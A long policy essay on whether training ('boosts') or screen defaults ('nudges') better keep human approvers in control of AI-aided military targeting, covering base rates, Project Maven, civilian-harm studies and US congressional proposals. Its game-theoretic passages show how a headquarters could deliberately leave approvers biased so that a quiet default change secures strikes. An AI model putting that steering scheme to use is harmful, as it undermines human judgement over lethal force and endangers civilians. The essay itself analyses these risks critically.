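If a forced check can become a habit, the line between nudging and boosting is hard to draw in practice. In *Nudge versus Boost: A Distinction Without a Normative Difference* (2018), the philosopher Andrew Sims and the economist Thomas Müller doubt that the line matters morally even where it can be drawn. Critics call behavioural policy illiberal, and some of its supporters answer that boosts largely escape the charge because they help people make their own choices. Sims and Müller reply that one can't infer whether an intervention is permissible just from its being a boost. They consider two ways of drawing the distinction, by standard examples and by causal mechanism, and argue that neither supports that inference without circular reasoning.

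### Sorting by example

A statistics tutorial differs from automatic enrolment in a pension plan in many ways, so it may look more respectful for reasons other than being a boost. It is also easy to invent a pair in which the nudge looks more respectful. Suppose one force sets every row to "hold" by default, explains why, and lets approvers switch the default off, while another drills its approvers to treat any long vehicle beside a barn as a launcher. The default treats approvers with more respect, even though it changes only their screens and the drill changes what they know how to do.

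An advocate of boosting would object that drilling people in a bad rule isn't a boost because it doesn't build competence. That is reasonable, but it means someone has to decide whether the training is good for the officer before calling it a boost, so calling it a boost can't be a reason to approve of it.

Visibility and the freedom to refuse raise the same problem. If a boost must by definition be visible and open to refusal, compulsory military training is not a boost. Otherwise, someone has to check whether each boost is visible and can be refused.

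### Sorting by mechanism

*Toward a Framework for Selecting Behavioural Policies* (Grüne-Yanoff, Marchionni and Feufel, 2018) explains how nudges and boosts work by treating behaviour (B) as the result of a person's surroundings (E) and her repertoire of mental shortcuts (R). It models behaviour under a nudge as B = h(E) because the surroundings reliably trigger the same shortcut, so a designer changes behaviour by changing the surroundings. It models behaviour under a boost as B = h(R, E) because the person chooses a shortcut that fits the situation, so a teacher can change behaviour by adding to the repertoire.

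Nudges and boosts work under different conditions. A nudge works only if the trigger is stable and most people react to it in much the same way, and its effect may change as they adapt. A boost works only if the rule can be taught and the learner is motivated, recognises when to use the rule, and has time to use it.

One of their civilian examples shows how a default can have unwanted effects when people differ. A company raised the default pension contribution for new employees from 3% to 6% of pay. The share choosing 6% rose from 24% to 49%, but fewer people chose rates above 7%, more chose rates below 3%, and the average contribution fell from 6.88% to 6.31%. Similarly, a "hold" default could stop careless approvals but also lead a diligent officer, who used to send a drone for a second look, to leave the row on "hold" instead.

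This account supports a partial reply to Sims and Müller. A boost needs the learner's active participation, whereas a nudge can work on someone who has never thought about the nudge. People who see no point in a lesson can usually block it by not learning. This kind of veto gives the distinction between boosts and nudges some moral significance.

Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues, however, expressly set ethics aside and ask only which policy will work in a given setting. Two policies can work differently and still be permissible for the same reasons. Drugs and surgery, for example, have different mechanisms, but a doctor needs the patient's consent for both. Officers may also have little power to refuse a boost, because an armed force can make their next posting depend on passing the course.

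The two mechanisms also become harder to distinguish over time. Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues cite an energy-saving programme whose effects, after two years of repeated nudges, faded by only 10% to 20% a year, and they suspect that such a nudge comes close to a boost. Habits formed this way can also be bad. In another study they cite, people who had received a good default were more likely to accept later defaults, even bad ones. An approver who has learned to trust a default of "hold" might therefore be easier to mislead with a default of "approve" on the next screen.

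In *Boosts vs. Nudges from a Welfarist Perspective*, Grüne-Yanoff (2018) argues on more directly moral grounds that boosts and nudges have to meet different requirements because they change behaviour differently. Both approaches are committed to judging what is good for people by their own considered attitudes. But someone who steers people towards an option, for example, needs to know that they would want it on reflection, while someone who teaches a skill can leave more of that judgement to them. On this view, an inspector can use the type of intervention to decide which questions to ask, but not to answer them.

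### Bovens and the boosters

Luc Bovens responded in 2025 to the call by Hertwig and his co-authors for governments to move from nudging to boosting. Bovens grants that nudging has "a cynical ring to it", because it seems to assume that people do the right thing only when tricked into it. He sums up the contrast this way: "Nudge takes people as they are. Boost takes people as they might be." He compares the contrast to a change in the Lord's Prayer. In the older wording, people ask God not to lead them into temptation, as a nudger might ask a government not to put bad choices in front of fallible people. In the newer wording, they ask God not to let them fall into temptation, which is closer to asking for strength.

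Bovens doubts that boosting is morally superior to nudging. He thinks academics invented labels such as "nudge", "boost" and "shove" for marketing, much as the word "glamping" drew more people to luxury campsites. Judging a policy requires looking at its details and where it operates.

Bovens's best example is about family meals. Hertwig and his co-authors recommend making them 50% longer, since children then eat more fruit and vegetables. Bovens points out that this makes the parent who plans the meals better at feeding the children, but by nudging them rather than improving their own abilities. The same intervention is therefore a boost for the parent and a nudge for the children. Likewise, a commander who learns to set sensible defaults on her unit's screens gains a skill, but the approvers who use those screens are only nudged.

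Hertwig, Michie and colleagues (2025), in *A reply to Luc Bovens*, accept that labels can oversimplify, but value them for calling to mind a set of ideas that show policymakers what a policy assumes about people and what values it serves. They would also reword Bovens's contrast to say that nudging reflects resignation to human limits, while boosting recognises human potential and tries to realise it. They think the evidence supports the more hopeful view of people, and cite a 1984 finding that studies showing poor judgement attracted most of the citations, although journals published a similar proportion of studies showing good judgement.

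This is a good defence of the labels as a way of communicating, but it doesn't answer Bovens's main point. A policymaker's opinion of people is separate from what the policy does to them. A force that thinks highly of its officers can still install a "hold" default, just as airlines give checklists to excellent pilots. It can also design a course out of contempt for the people who have to take it. Hertwig and colleagues say only that boosts "align more closely" with respect for agency, and what boosts are usually like can't settle a particular case.

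They have a stronger answer on breast screening, where Bovens had suggested boosting "a bit less" if full understanding would lead to more deaths. They object that the graphic he discussed left out false alarms and the harm these cause, so women needed more information than it gave. They also think it unwise to let people with vested interests, or designers who overlook differences in what patients want, make such trade-offs for them. In targeting, boosting a bit less might mean hiding the figure of 90 in 585 from approvers in case they withhold approval for too many real launchers. That would give whoever decided to hide it a great deal of power over the approvers.

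### A policymaker who keeps a bias alive

*Nudge Versus Boost: Agency Dynamics under Libertarian Paternalism* (Hertwig and Ryall, 2019) presents a formal version of that worry. It models a policymaker and a citizen who face a long series of decisions. Each time, the citizen sees a clue, such as a test result, and picks one of two actions. He gains 1 point if the action suits his own goals and loses 1 if it doesn't. The policymaker also gains or loses 1 point, depending on whether the action suits the policymaker's goals, which may differ from the citizen's. A bias makes the citizen misread the clue, and he never learns from experience.

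The policymaker can do nothing, nudge the citizen by changing how the clue appears to him, or boost him. A boost is free, works at once and permanently removes the bias, so nudges that rely on the bias stop working. After a nudge, the policymaker can still nudge or boost next time. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value".

Suppose the policymaker and the citizen agree in one kind of situation and disagree in another, nudges work in both, and the citizen never does what the policymaker wants if left alone. Let A be the policymaker's average gain per decision from situations of agreement, and C its average gain from getting its way in situations of disagreement, each weighted by how often those situations occur. If the policymaker always nudges, it gains A + C per decision. If it boosts, the citizen follows his own goals and the policymaker gains A − C. Boosting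 therefore gains it 2C less per decision, so a policymaker of this kind never boosts, however rare the disagreements are.

Hertwig and Ryall illustrate the model with base-rate neglect, the bias that matters most for target scores. Of patients with an elderly man's symptoms, 5% have bowel cancer and the rest have colitis, a less dangerous inflammation. A test identifies either disease correctly 90% of the time. If it indicates cancer, the chance that he has cancer is 32%, but he takes it to be 90%. He wants natural remedies for colitis and conventional treatment for cancer. The health authority wants him to have conventional treatment for colitis, because drugs often work, and natural remedies for cancer, because conventional cancer treatment at his age is expensive and barely prolongs life.

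Left alone, the man chooses correctly by his own standards 90% of the time. A boost would raise this to 95%. The nudge the authority prefers would lower it to 10%. The authority may believe it is helping him.

The model allows an exception when nudges fail in the situations where the two agree. The policymaker may then boost to solve today's problem, especially if it cares little about the future. The published formula seems to understate this possibility, because it multiplies today's gain by the probability of a situation that has already arisen. Correcting it makes boosting somewhat more likely in general, but the authority in the medical example still wouldn't boost.

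### Two months at a headquarters

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this could work in targeting. The approvers in a unit read a score of 94 as "94% certain". This month is quiet, and both the approvers and their headquarters want doubtful vehicles left alone. Headquarters can achieve this by setting a "hold" default or by teaching the approvers about base rates. Both methods are free and fully effective, and either one earns headquarters 1 point.

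There is a 20% chance of an offensive next month. If it happens, the headquarters would want doubtful vehicles struck quickly, but approvers who understood the odds of a mistake would still hold off. If the headquarters has only nudged the approvers, it can switch the default to "approve" and get the strikes it wants.

| Choice this month | This month | Next month if quiet (80%) | Next month if there is an offensive (20%) | Expected total |
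|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Boost | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1.6 |

The headquarters is better off not teaching its approvers to read the scores, even though teaching them would cost nothing and they agree about everything this month.

Now suppose approvers have learned to click past the "hold" default, so that only training prevents bad strikes in a quiet month. Without training, the headquarters loses a point this month and expects to lose 0.6 next month, or 1.6 points in total. Training still gives it 1.6 points, so it trains them. It would leave them untrained only if getting its way during an offensive mattered more than nine times as much as the outcome of a quiet month, as some headquarters might think it does.

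### Would a real command do this?

Hertwig and Ryall write about governments and citizens, so applying their model to an army is an inference. One important difference is that a headquarters can give orders. If it wants doubtful vehicles struck, it can tell approvers to accept more risk, without relying on their confusion about scores. But an order leaves a record, and an officer may refuse it as unlawful. A quiet change of default avoids both problems, so the option to nudge is most useful to a headquarters that does not want to put its wishes in writing.

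The model also assumes that a boost makes people immune to the nudge, but the experiments with green amenities give reason to doubt this. If trained approvers still follow the default, a headquarters gives up less by training them, and the training protects drivers less than the model implies.

Accountability helps only a little. In another version of the model, the policymaker serves for three periods and earns a bonus if the citizen's results have not been bad overall. The policymaker never boosts in the first period, and later boosts only if the bonus is large enough and poor results have put it at risk but not out of reach. If the citizen happens to do well despite being steered against his interests, the steering continues. Approvers can't vote out their headquarters, and without feedback on past strikes they would have trouble noticing that anything was wrong.

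Approvers may also go untrained for a more innocent reason. Hertwig and Ryall show that a well-meaning policymaker who shares the citizen's bias does nothing, because the policymaker thinks the citizen is already choosing well. Staff officers who themselves read 94 as 94% would likewise see no need to teach approvers about base rates. From outside, this would look much the same as deliberately leaving the bias in place. Inspectors could tell the two apart more easily by asking whether the staff know how often flags are right, and whether they have told the approvers.

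### Checking the features one by one

The model gives a reason to prefer boosts that doesn't depend on the name. A headquarters that teaches its approvers to read scores gives up some of its power over them, while one that sets a default keeps that power. But this is true only of training that lasts and that protects against the particular nudge. Someone has to check, as with visibility and the freedom to refuse. The designs for the launcher hunt combine these features in different ways:

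| Design | Can the approver see what it does? | Can she refuse it? | Does it last on another screen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained "hold" default | She sees the setting but may miss its effect | Yes, with a click | Probably not |
| "Hold" default with published reasons | Yes | Yes, with a click | Probably not |
| Printed line, "90 of 585" | Yes | Yes, she can ignore it | Only if she can work out such counts herself |
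| Compulsory course in base rates | Yes | Not the course, but she decides how to use it | Probably, at least for some weeks |
| Drilled rule with undisclosed reasons | She knows the rule but not what it favours | Not if she has orders to follow it | Yes |

The drilled rule in the last row is a boost on any account based on mechanism, since it adds a procedure to the approver's repertoire. It is also the hardest to defend, because it lasts, and an officer who learned a bad rule will take it with her to her next post.

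Sims and Müller therefore seem right that "boost" is not a moral category. The word is still useful as a rough prediction, because training is more often visible and lasting than a default is. If a force reports having "boosted" its approvers, an inspector knows where to start looking, but she still needs to read the course material, find out what happens to officers who question it, and test the approvers a few months later on an unfamiliar screen.

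## The view that pace and volume matter more than the screen

Several lawyers and researchers worry less about the screen than about how many recommended targets arrive and how fast. If a headquarters sends an approver 300 vehicles to review in an hour, she will decide most of them without a proper look, whatever the screen's default and whatever her training. An inspector could therefore approve both the training course and the screen even though nobody is examining the targets. Military officials reply that speed also saves lives.

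### The legal case for slowing down

Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, starts from the "reasonable military commander" standard. Lawyers use it to judge whether an attack's expected harm to civilians was excessive, by considering what a trained and competent commander would have decided in similar conditions. Dorsey fears that decision aids weaken the reasoning this standard depends on. In one of her examples, software produces so many targets so quickly that staff skip the checks entirely. She also expects slower damage to commanders' reasoning. A commander may stay close to an early casualty estimate after the facts change, and one who keeps following recommendations may lose the ability to judge without them.

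The standard judges a decision in its circumstances, and a short deadline is one of them. An approver with thirty seconds may have done as well as anyone could in that time. But the duty to verify targets also falls on those who plan an attack, so the officers who gave her thirty seconds should have to justify that choice too.

Militaries were using numerical limits to speed up approval before the current AI systems arrived. Dorsey describes the "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", which the United States and some allies have used. If the expected number of civilian deaths is below the cut-off, a strike may go ahead without approval from higher up. One Israeli operator told +972 Magazine that in Gaza the military could, without special permission, kill 20 civilians in a strike on anyone who had recently worn a Hamas uniform. Raising such a limit makes strikes faster without any change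 to the software, the screen or the training.

Zhou and Greipl make the most direct request for more time, writing on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), where Wen Zhou is a legal adviser. They worry that a hurried approver becomes a "human rubber stamp". They want users to have adequate time to question the software's output and a second source of data to check it against. They would also limit some aids to clearly defined tasks or settings, and they suggest that states legally review every aid that feeds into decisions to use force. They set no minimum time. A fixed minimum would be hard to defend, since an approver has less time to decide on a launcher about to fire than on a parked lorry.

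Blanchard and Bruun also worry about a "passive approver" but ask for less. They recommend that states consider separate international talks on decision aids, apply lessons from debates on autonomous weapons, and commission research on the gaps. Dorsey and Bo likewise urge regulators to look beyond autonomous weapons. Their point was topical in November 2026, when states at a United Nations conference were deciding whether to start negotiating a treaty on such weapons. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), the UN definition requires one system both to select and to strike a target. Software that nominates a thousand targets a day to a person who clicks "approve" would fall outside it.

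A long chain of software makes the approver's job harder still. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, interviewed in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, describes targeting systems as series of algorithms that feed into one another, each with its own flaws. If four programs in a row were each right 90% of the time and erred independently, all four would be right for only about 66% of targets. The approver sees one recommendation but may need to check four stages for mistakes.

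### The military case for speed

The argument for speed is that delay can also get people killed. A mobile launcher can fire and drive off within minutes, so an approver who takes ten minutes may spare the driver of a misidentified lorry but may also give a real launcher time to fire on a town. A force that finds the enemy's guns first also loses fewer of its own soldiers. Lee (2026), in *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*, reports that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told senators in April 2026 that the country "absolutely" had to stay ahead, and listed "targeting cycles" among the things AI improves.

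The military also collects more data than it has "trained eyeballs" to examine, Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, told Lee. Relying on slower human work would leave much of the video unwatched, including footage that shows civilians.

The main US effort is Project Maven, which the Pentagon began so that software could search drone video. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that Google left in 2018 after protests about its role and Palantir stepped in. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines data from drones, radar, satellites and text in one tool. It is widely reported that about 20 people using it can do targeting work that once took more than 2,000.

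That saves an enormous amount of labour, but it doesn't measure accuracy or show what the other 1,980 people used to do. Some presumably just copied coordinates between systems, but others may have caught mistakes. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, raises this concern in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Conventional planning involves many specialists and has built-in checks and balances, whereas he thinks it is almost impossible to follow how an AI system reached its plan.

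Speed could protect civilians as well. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a split between people who expect AI to reduce casualties and people who say it can't replace professional judgement. Zhou and Greipl partly agree with the first group. They accept that software could gather online reports of where civilians are, suggest weapons that would harm fewer of them, or recognise the emblems that mark protected sites. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

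The strongest version of this case is that software does the searching and leaves people more time to judge. That depends on whether the force uses the time saved to examine each nomination for longer or to handle more nominations. After US air strikes in Iraq in February 2024, the US official Schuyler Moore described using computer vision to find threats and said there had "certainly" been "more opportunities to target" in the previous 60 to 90 days, according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*. That sounds like more nominations, although a busier period of fighting could also explain the increase.

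A 2019 strike in Syria shows how much can depend on those few minutes. During the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Shabibi writes, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat, who lost an arm, said that he and his two friends were farm workers driving home from an olive press. Both friends died. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review. Maven had found a vehicle that people overlooked, as supporters of the technology want it to, but the detection did not show who was inside. When a vehicle is moving near a raid, a commander has little time to find out.

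### AI in the war with Iran

US forces used AI decision aids heavily to plan strikes in the 2026 war with Iran, according to Clark. In a commentary for Foreign Policy in Focus, Brian Hudson writes that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes. Even if that is right, "supported" could mean that the software nominated the target, or only that staff used it to share a map.

The public record does not show how many strikes began with a machine's nomination, how long approvers had, or how often the aids were wrong. The military may not know either. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a military spokesperson, asked about the 2024 strikes in Iraq, said it had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific air strikes. Those strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The Independent's *‘We want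 to use it for everything’* (2026) reports that a senior official boasted weeks after the strikes that AI had helped identify the targets.

This gap in the records also affects the choice between boosting and nudging, because a force that doesn't know which strikes relied on an aid can't tell whether a new course or a new default has improved its approvers' decisions.

The worst known incident of the war is the strike of 28 February 2026 on the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab. Hudson cites Iranian authorities' counts ranging from 155 to more than 175 dead, mainly pupils and their teachers. He writes that an initial US military inquiry found US forces likely responsible, but the Pentagon has not released a final public conclusion. The strike came days after a public dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, and Lawfare reports that some people speculated that Anthropic's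 model for defence work was partly to blame. No public finding establishes whether AI played any part in the strike.

Lawfare's commentary argues that this is the wrong question, because the Pentagon's process for choosing targets was deeply flawed with or without AI. That is also a reason not to blame everything on pace. A school doesn't move, so the argument about fleeting targets hardly applies to it, though a large campaign creates its own deadlines. An approver with an hour to spare could still approve a strike on a school if the file listed it as a barracks and nobody had checked.

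### Somalia before and after Maven

The best-known attempt to measure Maven's effect on civilians is the Airwars study of November 2026. It relies on reporting by the journalist Katrina Manson that Maven reached Baledogle Airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Airwars, which has tracked alleged US strikes in the country since 2007, compared its records for the two years before that date with those for the two years after. Bot Mutiny, a news site, summarises the results:

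| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths reflects the increase in the number of strikes. If the average number of civilians killed per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The additional strikes therefore account for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and a higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19 or so. The rise from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5 could easily be due to chance, since it compares about 9 strikes out of 64 with a little over 30 out of 153.

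The study can't show that Maven caused any of this. Shortly before the software arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The administration relaxed rules that had required near certainty that the target of a strike there was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. Shabibi acknowledges these factors and writes that establishing AI's role in a large enough sample of cases is "nigh impossible", since the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. A comparison with a country where the rules changed in the same way but Maven never arrived would help separate Maven's effect from that of the rule changes.

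The study doesn't support claims that early Maven made strikes safer, but it doesn't rule them out either, because looser rules around the same time could have masked any benefit. The software has changed a great deal since then. Manson reports that the first models' detection accuracy was below 30%, and sometimes below 10%, in new terrain with uncertain conditions, though she doesn't give these figures for Somalia in particular.

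The rival explanations matter to the argument about pace because they are themselves command decisions. Washington decided how certain and how senior an approver had to be. Either decision could have affected the number of strikes without any change to the software.

### What Congress has proposed

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-aided decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This goes further than most of the political debate, which has been about who makes the final decision. President Trump has said he would not allow AI to make lethal decisions, and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand complained in April that she had not heard Hegseth rule out letting AI make final targeting decisions. Both concerns would be met, at least on paper, if a person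 clicked "approve" every two seconds.

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 8 June. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems that use AI to generate, prioritise or recommend targets, among other things. For those systems, it would regulate both screens and training:

- Trained operators must be able to understand the interface readily, including which actions are theirs and which are the machine's.
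- The system must report on the quality and sufficiency of its data in real time or close to it.
- Operators and commanders must have adequate training in what the system can and can't do, with a review every quarter.
- The system must keep records of target data, decision logic and operators' actions, in enough detail for a later review.

The bill's rules on records would make it harder for the military to say that it had no way of knowing. But the bill is weak on review time. Under it, tests "may" examine whether operators have enough time to exercise judgement and can reject recommendations, so a testing programme could comply without ever timing anyone.

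The exemptions matter even more for targeting aids. The bill's design and training rules would not apply to a system whose only purpose is to identify potential targets, or to systems that are not weapon systems. A separate program that sends nominations to an approver, who then calls in an aircraft, might be exempt on either ground. The bill does hold a "designated commander", defined as the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the system, accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much AI contributed. That officer may never see an individual nomination but could at least change how fast nominations arrive.

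The Senate referred the bill to its Armed Services Committee, and neither chamber has passed it as a separate measure.

The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill deals with targeting aids more directly. It would have the Pentagon establish or revise guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or "materially" influences decisions about using force, including target development. The Pentagon first published Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and last updated it in 2023. Clark calls the proposal a "big change". Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, favours oversight but thinks it would be difficult to loosen the restrictions quickly enough as the technology improves. The text that Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes specifies which systems the guidelines must cover but sets no standard for screens, training or review time, so the Pentagon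 would have to decide whether to include them.

The committee handling the Senate's defence bill approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). An amendment from Senator Mark Kelly aims to keep people in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) welcome such steps but see important gaps in the protection of civilians.

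None of these provisions was law by the autumn. Senate Democrats blocked the defence bill in July over the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's version had passed only the Armed Services Committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. To become law, the change to Directive 3000.09 would still have to be in the final text that both chambers agree on.

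### Who sets the deadline

One objection to boosting is that nobody can use a trained skill in thirty seconds, so a force should rely on cautious defaults. This may beg the question, because it assumes the thirty seconds are fixed. In the example of the twelve vehicles, the aircraft's fuel did limit the approver to six minutes, but the time per vehicle also depended on choices. Somebody set the score at which the aid flags a vehicle, gave all twelve to one approver, and sent one aircraft with no replacement. A second approver would have doubled the time for each vehicle.

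Such changes mean missing some real targets. In the invented tally of 585 flagged vehicles, only 60 scored 90 or more. A headquarters that nominated only those would cut its approvers' work by about nine-tenths, but it would also drop 54 of the 90 launchers. A commander could reasonably refuse to do that while rockets are landing on a town. She would then be giving up some scrutiny to catch more launchers, and she should have to defend that choice.

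The enemy sets some deadlines, and changing the roster won't extend them. If a crew is raising a launch tube, the approver has to decide immediately. It would help if each nomination stated its deadline and the reason for it. An approver who sees only a countdown may assume that a launcher is about to fire. If the approver knows that the decision is due by 14:06 because the aircraft is low on fuel, they can ask for another aircraft.

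More time would not be enough on its own, though. In the experiment with pictured meals, making people wait 30 seconds had no clear advantage over making them click. An approver who misreads a score of 94 as 94% certainty may still misread it after five minutes. Besides time to reason, she needs information or skills that help her interpret the score, so screens and skills would still matter if approvals were slower.

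Hudson suggests tying pace to results. Software engineers sometimes work with an "error budget". If a service fails more often than an agreed limit, they stop releasing new features until they understand the problem. He asks why a system built to speed up strikes has no equally clear public requirement to slow down after grave harm to civilians. A force could apply the idea by suspending one type of nomination after a confirmed strike on the wrong target. This would give headquarters a reason not to confirm its mistakes, so someone outside the chain of command would have to count them.

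## Which design leaves the decision with the approver

Even with ten minutes for each vehicle, an approver may click "approve" because the cursor was resting there. An inspector has to know how the approver reached the decision to judge whose decision it was. Philosophers have studied this problem as a question of autonomy, or self-government, and their work suggests four conditions that a force could check.

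### What makes a decision someone's own

The language of authorship owes much to the philosopher Joseph Raz, who described the autonomous person as "a (part) author of his own life" (quoted in Arvanitis and Kalliris, *A Self-Determination Theory account of Self-Authorship*, 2017). Raz contrasts this person with people who act under coercion and people who drift through life without choosing. He was describing whole lives, but autonomy can also vary from one choice to another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), addicted smokers may govern their lives in general and still be unable to control their smoking. An approver might likewise run her unit well but approve a list of targets without really choosing them.

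In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that meaningful human control requires tracking and tracing. Meaningful human control is the principle that people, not computers, should control decisions to use lethal force and bear moral responsibility for them.

Tracking means that what a system does varies with the relevant facts and with people's moral reasons. Suppose a commander uses a method to check whether children are present at a target. The method tracks the truth if it would indicate children when they are there and not when they aren't. A run of correct answers doesn't prove that a method tracks the truth. In one example, software learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, so it would have classed a husky in the snow as a wolf.

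Tracing means that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

A "hold" default could satisfy both requirements without the approver giving it a thought. The reasons that a system tracks may be those of a designer or a legislator, so the default could be under the control of the officer who set it. Authorship is more demanding, because it concerns the approver herself:

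1. She understands what the recommendation means.
2. She would decide differently if the evidence were different.
3. She can give the reasons that actually moved her.
4. She endorses the way the screen or her training influenced her.

Understanding is the easiest to check. An inspector can ask the approver what a score of 94 means and how the odds would change if the same flag came from a region with ten times as many launchers.

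The inspector can test whether the approver responds to evidence by showing her two recordings of the same vehicle that differ in one fact, such as whether a family is standing beside it. Her decision should change between the two recordings, but it should stay the same if the inspector changes only the vehicle's place in the list or the default setting.

The inspector also needs to check the approver's stated reasons, because people sometimes invent reasons afterwards without knowing it. If she says the launch rail convinced her, the inspector can show her a similar vehicle without the rail. If she approves that one too, the rail probably didn't convince her.

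Endorsement is harder to establish. Arvanitis and Kalliris argue that a person can be influenced from outside and still be autonomous, as long as she assents to the influence. An inspector could therefore tell the approver how a default or a course has been shown to affect people's decisions, and ask whether she would keep it. But the same influence may have produced her assent, a difficulty that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* calls the problem of origins. Some philosophers respond by looking at how a person came to hold her views. A force could at least show the approver cases where the rule or default fails before asking for her opinion, and make sure that a critical answer doesn't harm her career.

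Philosophers disagree about which of these conditions is essential. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes one view on which an addict who doesn't object to his addiction governs himself, and another on which he must also be able to respond to a wide range of reasons for and against what he does. An inspector needn't settle this, because an approver who happily endorses a bad screen and one who understands the evidence but acts from habit are both dangerous to the driver. It therefore makes sense to look for all four conditions and to treat authorship as a matter of degree.

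### Four approvers and one vehicle

Suppose vehicle 7 is a long shape under a tarpaulin and has a score of 88. Four approvers, each using a different design, leave it on hold. The driver is equally safe in all four cases until a second drone sends a new picture.

The first approver left the vehicle on "hold" because it started there. She never opened the row, so the new picture won't change her decision. A more deliberate colleague might know that unopened rows stay on hold, agree with that policy, and spend her six minutes on other vehicles. The policy would then be her own decision, though she has no view about vehicle 7. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly argue that someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has to answer for the result.

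An approver can also see a default without acting on it. In *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, Parmer separates the nudge, which is a feature of the surroundings, from the moment when it triggers a mental shortcut and from the action that follows. An approver who studies vehicle 7 and decides to wait has made her own decision, even if the row was already marked "hold".

A "hold" default also can't produce a strike by itself. The approver has to override it to approve a vehicle as a target, so it mainly replaces the decision to wait, whereas an "approve" default would replace the lethal decisions.

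The second approver works out the counts from the unit's tally for scores below 90 and puts the chance at about 10%. She knows a pass from the independent radar would raise it to about 53%, so she asks for one. She can explain why she is waiting and what would change her mind. She can check the arithmetic she was taught, but she depends on whoever compiled the tally.

The third approver, who has orders to apply the three-question rule, holds off because no second source shows a launcher. Now suppose the new picture shows a launch rail and no civilians nearby, but the vehicle's tyres have burned away. It is a wreck from last week, and striking it again would achieve nothing. All three answers now permit approval, so an approver who has learned only the rule may approve the strike. The counts wouldn't help much either, because they don't distinguish working launchers from wrecks. Whether approvers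 use the rule or the counts, they need to understand what the strike is for to notice the problem.

The fourth approver had to record a judgement before seeing the aid's score, and clicked "can't tell", so the score can't have influenced that answer. If she switches to "launcher" after seeing the 88, the record shows that the score changed her answer. Switching may be reasonable, but only if she knows how reliable an 88 is, and she doesn't learn that from the forced check.

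| Approver | Understands the recommendation | Would respond to new evidence | Can give her reasons | Endorses the influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the default | Not necessarily | Not if the row stays closed | Often only that she didn't reach it | Only if she knows what the default does |
| Works out the counts | Yes | Yes, where it affects the odds | Yes | Probably, since she can check the sum |
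| Applies a taught rule under orders | She knows the rule but perhaps not its basis | Only where it affects one of the three answers | She can give the three answers | Depends on whether she may dispute the rule |
| Records her judgement first | Only if she already has the skill | Yes, though she may then defer to the score | Partly, and the record shows any change of mind | Probably, since the check favours no answer |

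These entries are predictions based on how the designs work, and a force would have to test them. An approver who can work out the counts probably has the most authorship of the decision, and a forced check would probably add to it by giving her a chance to form a view first. A drilled rule probably does little better than a default that the approver understands.

### Drills, orders and instructors

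That last comparison is a problem for advocates of boosting, because an approver who has asked the same three questions 2,000 times may answer them with as little thought as she would give to accepting a default. The military studies of simple rules do not resolve this problem, since they measured accuracy, memory and workload but did not test whether people understood why the rules worked.

Acting without reflection is not always a fault, though. In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019), the philosopher Neil Levy cites a study in which expert handball players chose worse options when they had more time to think. A person's quick response can still be her own if she is responding to the right evidence and can stop when something doesn't fit.

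Tracing also applies here. A drunk driver is responsible for a crash, even if he was too drunk to avoid it, because he chose to drink. A drilled approver's quick decision may similarly trace back to when she learned why the questions come in that order and where they fail. If nobody explained this to her, her decision traces back only to the instructor's understanding.

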